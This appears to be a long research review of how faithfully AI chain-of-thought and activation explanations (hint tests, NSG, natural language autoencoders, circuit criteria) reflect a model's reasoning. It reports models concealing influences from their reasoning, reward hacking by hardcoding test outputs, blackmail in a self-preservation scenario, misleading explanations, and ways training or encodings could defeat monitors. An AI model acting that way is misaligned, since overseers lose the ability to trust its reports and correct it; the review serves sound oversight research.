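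However, faithful@*k* rises with *k* whenever the rate of mention is above zero. In the example it rises from 10% to 76% although the model has not changed. A model that concealed the hint in nine chains out of ten, for any reason, would produce the same curve. An overseer usually sees only the chain that led to the answer, so the relevant figure is normally the 10%.

Sampling more chains also doesn't allow any single chain to be longer, so the experiment doesn't directly test compression. Anthropic found that chains that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were evidently not omitting it to save space.

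Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they were picking out lucky samples. They reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every type of hint, apart from differences in the starting rate, but the curve rises steeply for the Professor hint and stays nearly flat for the other two.

But differences in the starting rate may be enough to explain the pattern. On the largest set of questions, Gemma mentioned the Professor hint in 246 of the 1,427 cases in which it switched its answer (17%), and the Metadata hint in 10 of 2,282 (0.4%). If each sample had the same independent chance of a mention, 16 samples would include at least one mention 95% of the time for Professor and 7% of the time for Metadata. Chance alone would therefore produce a steep curve for Professor and a nearly flat one for Metadata. Results from the larger model Qwen-3-32B weaken the reply further,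 because its curve rose under all three hints, though most under Professor.

### Reasoning that carries a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava's mediation experiment supports their view better. A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(prompt, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The two effects are then:

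- direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, original chain) − *p*(plain prompt, original chain);
- indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, hinted chain) − *p*(plain prompt, original chain).

In an invented example, a model writes one chain of thought without a hint and another with it. Given the plain prompt and the chain written without the hint, the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping that chain raises the figure to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Keeping the plain prompt but using the chain written with the hint raises it from 10% to 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. The indirect effect passes entirely through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

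Zaman and Srivastava found that the Professor hint had an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, using chains that did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for the Metadata hint, and the indirect effect for the Black Squares hint. Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its hinted chains made the hinted answer less likely under the Metadata hint.

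In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues traced the indirect effect sentence by sentence in a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised the rate of a wrong answer by at least 10 points. For each question, they selected a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the chain's first sentence into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences.

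Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, hinted chains contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. A related post, *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests two reasons models leave the hint out. Training could teach them to omit it, or the sentences in a chain may be there to help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint doesn't help with that.

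These results count against the idea that such a chain is merely a story the model writes after settling on an answer. They are less comforting for an overseer, because an argument that sways a model with no hint may sway a human reader too. When the hinted answer is wrong, a careful reader can find errors in the chain. Zaman and Srivastava show hinted chains that misstate facts, and one that treats an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear. The reader could discover that the reasoning was bad, but not that a professor's opinion had influenced it.

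When a decision is a matter of judgment, the reasoning may contain no wrong step. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess the same résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention such influences, but the names changed which considerations the model raised, and this helped explain its bias. For instance, a remark that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model toward rejection. A reader who saw only one chain of thought would probably find that remark reasonable.

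Macar and colleagues also found a failure that the hint test cannot detect, in a fictional scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. The chains included statements that the model's survival came before other ethical concerns. Removing these statements and resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The chain gives a reason that had little effect, rather than omitting one that mattered. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of soundness, which is closer to inaccuracy than to incompleteness.

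### Faithfulness as information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, disagree with Zaman and Srivastava about the place of completeness and make it one of three requirements for faithfulness. In their framework, information should flow from the prompt *P* to the chain of thought *C* and then to the answer *A*. An unfaithful model takes a shortcut from *P* to *A*. Their requirements are:

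- *Sufficiency*: H(*A* | *C*) is low. H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read only the chain.
- *Completeness*: I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, here the amount by which the prompt would reduce that remaining uncertainty.
- *Necessity*: *A* depends causally on *C*, so changing the chain can change the answer.

Suppose a model weighs options B and D in its chain of thought without deciding between them. A reader who sees only the chain gives each option a 50% chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. A reader who also sees the prompt, with the professor's hint, is certain the model will answer B. The prompt supplies one bit of information missing from the chain, so the chain is neither sufficient nor complete.

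If the chain instead argues firmly for B, still without naming the professor, it leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to remove, so it is complete by this definition. Even a chain that ended by announcing the answer would be complete. Completeness in this sense doesn't require the chain to mention everything that influenced the answer, and reasoning nudged by an unmentioned influence could meet all three requirements.

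This makes the dispute with Zaman and Srivastava smaller than it appears. Jia and colleagues count a direct effect of the prompt as a failure of completeness, while Zaman and Srivastava count an indirect effect as evidence that the reasoning was more than an after-the-fact story. Both would be right in the invented case above, which has a direct effect of 30 points and an indirect effect of 25.

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* had already questioned whether an answer should depend only on the chain. On an easy question, the model may have computed the answer before it starts to write. Its chain could then describe its reasoning accurately even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Conversely, an answer could depend on a message in the chain that no human reader would notice. The three requirements therefore suit an overseer who wants the visible reasoning to control the answer,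 but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the chain describes the model's reasoning accurately.

Jia and colleagues measured sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the chain. Their main measures of completeness and necessity use gradients, which show how strongly the answer responds to a tiny change in each token (a word or part of a word). They add up these sensitivities separately for the prompt, the chain and the answer's own tokens. If the prompt's share of the total is 30%, the chain's 60% and the answer's 10%, the 30% indicates how much the model bypasses its chain, and the 60% how much it uses the chain. The shares must total 100%, so when the prompt's share falls, the chain's usually rises. The two measures therefore provide less independent evidence than two separate requirements would suggest.

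To validate their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to its chain, ranked them in the opposite order. One possible explanation is that a model that openly follows a hint can still follow it from the prompt when its chain is removed. With only two models, a measure with no validity would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly.

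The training results are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. Jia and colleagues kept the rewards the same but changed how the model learned from them. In their most consistent method, *CoT Gradient*, only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight update.

They first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that each came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to follow wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four modified methods made the model mention the guesses much more often. With CoT Gradient, the model also solved more of the problems that came with a wrong guess.

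They also trained a larger Gemma model to repair computer programs, rewarding it for passing a set of visible tests. The model often wrote a table of the right outputs for those tests instead of fixing the program. Under ordinary training, its chain of thought described routine debugging and almost never showed the table. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods made the table appear in the chain much more often, but did not stop the model from cheating. In the published examples, the chain contains the table's code but no admission that it is a trick, so an overseer would still have to recognize it as one.

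In a third test, a Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems without hints and then given wrong hints for the first time. The ordinary and CoT Gradient versions followed the hints about equally often. The ordinary version disclosed this less and less often as training went on, while the hint's influence remained visible in about 90% of the relevant CoT Gradient chains.

### Reasoning the answer does not need

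A chain of thought meets the necessity requirement if the model uses it, and it is parsimonious if everything in it is needed. Suppose a chain has 40 steps and the answer depends on five of them. Altering one of the five could change the answer, so the chain as a whole meets the necessity requirement, even though most of it is superfluous. A terse chain that the model ignores would be parsimonious but fail the necessity requirement.

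Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closer to the missing part by measuring efficiency alongside faithfulness. They have a language model draw a graph that shows which earlier steps logically support each later step. Steps with no path to the answer are *off-path*. They then measure how much each step, and the answer, depends on what came before it:

- unfaithfulness = dependence on earlier steps outside the logical support / total dependence;
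- inefficiency = dependence that belongs to off-path steps / total dependence.

Suppose the total is 10 units. If 2 units come from earlier steps that give no logical support, unfaithfulness is 20%. If 3 units belong to steps that don't lead to the answer, inefficiency is 30%.

The inefficiency score changes with the prompt as expected. On a set of mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model had an inefficiency score of 35.6% with an ordinary prompt, 17.7% when Liu and colleagues told it to avoid redundant reasoning, and 48.5% when they told it to elaborate on its off-path steps. Most of the off-path steps were unnecessary for the answer. Deleting them and generating the answer again changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

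Even so, efficiency in this sense is related to parsimony but not identical to it. Liu and colleagues distinguish efficiency from brevity, because a long aside adds little to the score if it depends little on the steps before it. Parsimony would count that aside as padding however it arose. The two also differ in the purpose a step must serve. A chain might contain a plan to cheat, a rejection of that plan and then an honest solution. The rejected plan is off-path, but it may be the part an overseer most wants to read. Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen3 model on chains with the off-path steps removed. Its inefficiency on the mathematics problems was then 10.0%, compared with 13.3% before either kind of training and 16.8% after standard training on complete chains. If such training also removes rejected plans, it could make the reasoning more efficient but less complete for the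 overseer.

| Measure | What it tests | Nearest part of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | whether the chain mentions a planted influence | completeness, for one fact |
| Filler Tokens and FUR | whether the reasoning affects the answer | none |
| Sufficiency | whether the chain is enough to predict the answer | none |
| Completeness, as information flow | whether the prompt adds anything the chain lacks | completeness, but without requiring a mention |
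| Necessity | whether the answer depends on the chain | none |
| Inefficiency | how much dependence belongs to off-path steps | parsimony, judged by the answer's needs |

### Training that discourages disclosure

Training could also make omissions more common. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* predicts unfaithful chains of thought where training discourages a model from revealing its actual reasoning. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentioned 70, and afterwards still takes 100 but mentions only 35. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would wrongly conclude that the model was taking half as many.

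Compression would be a poor explanation for such a change, since the penalty favors reasoning that leaves shortcuts out. The reasoning could become less complete without containing a false sentence, so checking only accuracy might miss the problem. The change would also be the opposite of the result in the program-repair experiment, where Jia and colleagues made cheating more visible without making it rarer. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they have developed a framework for analyzing when developers can train on the chain of thought without seriously threatening its readability.

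## Judging an explanation by what it lets a reader predict

Mayne and colleagues avoid planted hints by testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a model rejects a job applicant and explains that it does not consider gender, a reader will expect the same decision about an otherwise identical applicant of the other gender. If the decision changes, the explanation has misled the reader.

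Mayne and colleagues don't require an explanation to have helped produce the answer. They expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so fewer explanations would have a causal role.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues call their measure Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
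2. The researchers pick a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the second case. It predicts the first model's answer to the second case twice, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

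The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (Acc<sub>with exp</sub> − Acc<sub>without exp</sub>) / (1 − Acc<sub>without exp</sub>)

Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, NSG is 9/30, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 30%, because accuracy could rise by only ten points. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made prediction worse.

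Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. No explanation could have removed all of them, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different attempts. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, the researchers estimated that the highest possible score was 77.8%.

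The result depends heavily on the choice of the second case. Earlier researchers often inserted random words or had a language model rewrite the question, which could produce medically implausible patients. If the second case is too different from the first, predicting the answer may require information the explanation doesn't give. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help the predictor work out what weight the model would give a dollar bill. Real cases that differ in one or two features largely avoid both problems.

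### A model's own explanation and an outsider's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than any sensible explanation would. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by between 1.7 points (Gemma 3) and 4.3 points (GPT-5). The advantage held even when the outside model was stronger.

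Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They allow that a model may have gained this knowledge by learning facts about its own behavior during training, rather than through introspection.

The same figures give less support to NSG as a measure of faithfulness. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from outside models, so the outside explanations produced 88% as much gain. In the other four families, they produced between 91% and 95% as much. An outside model has no access to the reasoning it describes and can only guess how a model would treat such a case. That guess may well be right, in which case the explanation is accurate. But since outside explanations score nearly as well, a high NSG is weak evidence that a model has reported on its own computation.

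### What the gain rewards

NSG rewards completeness more than accuracy or parsimony. An explanation raises the score by supplying criteria that the predictor had not already guessed. An explanation that omits a deciding factor tends to score lower when that factor differs between the two cases.

NSG penalizes a false statement only when it leads to a wrong prediction. Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, but its explanation cites their low income. If income and postcode usually change together in the test cases, a predictor who believes the explanation will usually predict the model's decisions correctly. Features are often correlated in real data, so realistic test cases may make this error harder to catch.

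Parsimony has almost no effect on the score, because repetition and irrelevant facts don't lower it as long as the predictor still finds the useful part.

NSG also subtracts the predictions that explanations spoil from those they correct. Suppose a predictor makes 30 errors in 100 cases. One set of explanations corrects 15 of them but spoils six good predictions, while another corrects nine and spoils none. Both score 30%, but an overseer would prefer the second set. Mayne and colleagues therefore also count "highly misleading" explanations, which leave all five predictors wrong. The rates they list range from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B.

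GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and said that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve, killing the men. The explanation omitted gender and stated a principle the model didn't follow. NSG counts a reader's wrong prediction but doesn't show which failure caused it.

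Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas of this kind, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues point out that NSG is an average and guarantees nothing about the worst case. They tested models that had no clear reason to misreport, and they leave open how the score would change for a model trying to hide its reasons.

### Explanations trained on a reader's success

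The predictors in these experiments had no influence on the explanations they read. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), by contrast, uses a reader's success as its training signal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic to put a model's *activations* into words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An activation is the long list of numbers that represents a network's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. An NLA describes the whole list, whereas a description of a single feature covers one recurring component of such states.

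An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One round of training works like this:

1. The researchers take an activation *h* from the original model.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in place of a word and writes a short explanation *z*.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only *z* and produces its best guess at the original numbers, *ĥ*.
4. The error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², trains both. The reconstructor learns to make better guesses from the same words, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for words that lead to a smaller error.

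Researchers report how well the reconstructor rebuilds activations as the fraction of variance explained. They divide the reconstructor's average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

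This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and they penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that the method relies on reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation encodes or can check an explanation directly. It defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

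The method has been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, so the researchers suspected, and then found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another test, AI agents had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

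Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, although the pattern was noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though this pattern might suggest that training would lower it. Meanwhile, the explanations became more informative and the writing got steadily worse.

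### Three judges

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated these changes by giving NLA explanations to three judges, all running on the same language model but with access to different material:

- The *utility* judge sees only the explanation and answers questions about the original text or the model's behavior.
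- The *source-support* judge splits the explanation into claims and checks each against the text that the model had read.
- The *writing* judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, internal contradictions and avoidable repetition or filler.

Source support, utility and the writing score only partly match accuracy, completeness and parsimony. Source support measures accuracy against the input text. Utility is close to completeness, but it measures how many questions a reader can answer rather than how many needed facts the explanation contains. Within the writing score, only the count of repetition and filler measures parsimony, and the rest measures readability.

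Lek and colleagues first scored the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. On 12 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic, sentiment or tense, the utility judge was right 79.4% to 85.7% of the time. It also picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet between 76.3% and 92.6% of the explanations' claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text.

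One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both useful and wrong. The text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave three wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could learn from it what kind of text the model was processing but would get the name wrong.

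Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs from scratch on three open models to see how the scores changed during training. As rebuilding improved, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. The correlation between rebuilding quality and an index combining the two was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Quantities that rise together will correlate whether or not one causes another, so these figures don't prove that better rebuilding requires more errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used different models and judges, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, and neither study found that accuracy improved.

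Usefulness did improve over the same period. Lek and colleagues measured it with pairs of similar texts that have different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the utility judge assigned to the right answer when given the matching explanation with the probability it assigned when given the other text's explanation. At the start of training, the first was typically about two to three times the second. Within a few hundred updates, it was about three to eleven times the second. The explanations now contained information specific to each text, even though a growing share of their claims had no support in it.

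### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the rebuilding error can measure. A reconstructor that has to commit to one guess does best by guessing the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If activations and guesses both have length 1, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖,

where *μ*(*z*) is that average. Information that leaves the average unchanged therefore earns no reward.

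In their illustration, an activation is an arrow that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. With no explanation, a guess of "right" has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2 depending on the true direction, which averages 2. If the explanation is "horizontal", it rules out half the directions, but the same guess has a squared error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The verbalizer therefore gains nothing by giving this explanation, even though it is true and informative.

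Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a second clue. It sees the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, *x* = *ah* + *bε*, where *ε* is random noise and *a* and *b* set the mixture. Its task is to work out the noise. Suppose the arrow points right and the noise has pushed the copy about halfway toward "up". Without an explanation, the reconstructor can't tell which of the two is the original. "Horizontal" rules out "up", so the error falls and the verbalizer earns a reward. That reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

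*R* = −½ ∫ E‖*ε* − *ε̂*‖² d*λ*

Here *ε̂* is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and *λ* = log(*a*²/*b*²) is the noise level, which runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost all signal).

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standard | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
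| Gemma-3-12B | standard | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | standard | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept classification accuracy about the same and reduced both kinds of defect in all three models. The task closest to Mayne and colleagues' idea was predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. On that task, the score rose by 2.4 points for Gemma but fell by 2.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Apertus.

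Even with Flow-NLA, most claims lacked support. The new reward still doesn't check claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between their training runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the new objective.

### Claims the input text cannot settle

The source-support judge compares an explanation with the text the model had read, but the explanation is supposed to describe the model's state. A claim with no basis in the text may still be true of that state.

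Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a likely case. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The text doesn't mention one, so a source-support judge could reasonably mark those claims as unsupported. But the explanation had apparently picked up a plan, because the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers also tested this by editing the explanation to refer to a mouse, having the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and adding the difference to the model's state. When they added it at high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the method worked cleanly only about half the time.

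The explanations for this couplet also referred to a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". That claim is about the text, so no fact about the model's state can make it true. The figure of 76.3% to 92.6% probably mixes claims about the text with claims about the state. It could also err in the other direction, since a claim can match the text and still misdescribe the state. For example, a passage may mention Dallas several times while the activation at a given word encodes something else.

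### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the rebuilding test. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. One links the state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the other interprets it as a decision to break bad news gently. The first clause is enough to pick out the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second characterizes what the state does. If someone replaced the second clause with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, not because the account was false.

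The experiment in which deleting true claims did more harm does not answer this objection, because the researchers deleted only claims about the text. Their steering experiments come closer. In one, the user asked for odd numbers, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave even ones because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, and it then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited word identified a state that matters to the choice. They reply that the evidence came from intervening in the model, not from the rebuilding score, and that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

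Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" wherever they occur, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it makes its guess. Call the swap *σ*, the verbalizer AV and the reconstructor AR. The two swaps cancel:

(AR ∘ *σ*⁻¹) ∘ (*σ* ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Every rebuilding score stays the same, but a human reader now learns the opposite of the truth. So no rebuilding score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will understand the explanation correctly. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and Denamganaï found that they didn't account for the failures in his experiments. He does cite a real case of a gap between an explanation's score and what a reader can learn from it. Zhang and Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible explanations, and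 it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one.

Denamganaï tested how well a reader could use an NLA's explanations to recognize true accounts of a conversation. He ran 96 logged ChatGPT conversations through Qwen2.5-7B and had the model's NLA explain one activation from each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, and false versions that changed one or two claims. A judge that saw only the NLA's explanation scored 0.86 at telling the true account from accounts of other conversations, where chance is about 0.5. It scored only 0.615 at telling the true account from the altered versions, and 0.563 on the same task when given an explanation from the wrong conversation. The gain from having the right explanation was therefore only 12% of the gap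 between 0.563 and a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B, it was about 25%. When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was more than 90%.

This calculation has the same form as NSG, but it gives a low score to explanations that had looked useful, because the questions are different. Many of Lek and colleagues' tasks are about the general character of a text, where a wrong name does little harm. Denamganaï's altered accounts differ from the truth only in details, which are the part of an NLA explanation most likely to be false.

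Šekrst and Geld's remedy is closer to Mayne and colleagues' view than their own title suggests. They want researchers to test a sample of characterizing claims by changing the model's state, and to give credit in proportion to the predictions that come true. They also want each explanation to separate identifying claims from characterizing ones and to mark untested characterizations as hypotheses. They worry most about cases with no independent check, such as whether a model believes it is being tested.

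### Tests based on auditing

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests on Qwen3-8B that resemble an auditor's work. One test measures whether an NLA can reveal knowledge the model has but doesn't report when asked. The researchers removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked the model to guess a blogger's age group, an essayist's native language or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the document. This result may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

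Every test score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, explanations kept getting better at revealing a word that researchers had trained the model to keep secret. But they became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may replace facts an auditor wants with facts that help the reconstructor more.

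The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. A judge scored each explanation higher for true, specific claims and lower for false ones. It checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what the model expected next against sampled continuations. The continuations partly address the problem of claims that the text can't settle. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA had wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the reward described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". That is accurate but tells the reader less, even though the judge was told to give almost no credit for vague statements. Applying the reward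 only in the last 50 rounds worked better. Accuracy rose substantially with little extra vagueness, and the main loss was that the explanations mentioned concepts injected into the model less often.

The accuracy reward did not help with the question most like Mayne and colleagues' test. Bazzani and Mossing showed the model 30 questions with a black square beside each correct option, then a final question with the square beside a wrong one. When the model answered wrongly, a judge read the explanation and estimated whether the square had caused the error. Neither longer training nor their changes to the method improved the judge's estimates after the first 100 rounds.

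They connect this with a finding by Karvonen and colleagues, who tested whether several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, helped predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior. None did better than reading the transcript alone. The utility judge in Lek and colleagues' study had no access to the text, so its scores measure what an explanation contains, not what it adds for a reader who already has the text, as an auditor usually does.

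Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how a model would have behaved under other conditions. Denamganaï's results count against this, at least for some models. In his version of the hint test, the correct explanation depended on whether a hint had caused the model's answer, which the transcript does not reveal. A linear probe fitted to the activations could detect the hint's influence in both of his models. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information the probe had detected.

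## Whether the three parts mean the same thing for circuits and features

Researchers describe a network's computation in diagrams called *circuits* as well as in words. A circuit shows which small part of the network they think performs a particular task. They test circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which resemble accuracy, completeness and parsimony but only partly match them.

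### Switching components off

A language model consists of layers of components, including *attention heads*, which move information between positions in a text. To find out whether a head matters for a task, researchers *ablate* it (switch it off) and see whether the model does worse. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and see whether the circuit alone can still do the task.

A head can be turned "off" in different ways. The simplest is to set its output to zero, but later components may depend on the output the head usually gives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead uses *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes the part of the output that varies from text to text and keeps the constant part.

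"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, completes sentences that mention two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Performance was measured as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one, which averaged 3.56. The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice, some turn attention away from that name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The reference texts each had three unrelated names, so an ablated head no longer carried any information about which name appeared twice.

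### Three criteria and two parallel circuits

Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average task performance of whatever is still switched on. *K* is a set of components to remove, and *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without them. Wang and colleagues' criteria are then:

- *Faithfulness*: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- *Completeness*: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| is small for every *K* within *C*, so the circuit and the model respond alike to any removal.
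- *Minimality*: for every component *v* in *C*, there is some *K* for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large, so each component matters at least once certain others have gone.

To show why faithfulness is not enough, Wang and colleagues imagine a model *M* with two identical sub-circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, that run in parallel. Either is enough to do the task. *F* is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails. A researcher who has found only *C*₁ proposes it as the whole circuit. *F*(*M*) and *F*(*C*₁) are both 1, so there is no faithfulness gap. Removing *C*₁ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a performance of 0, while the model still has *C*₂ and a performance of 1. This is the largest possible difference, so *C*₁ is incomplete.

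A circuit that contains both sub-circuits is complete. It is also minimal, because removing one component of *C*₁ takes performance from 1 to 0 if the researcher has already removed *C*₂. Removing that component changes nothing while *C*₂ can still do the task.

### What the criteria showed in GPT-2 small

The real circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reached 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to establish. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup heads and included them in the circuit.

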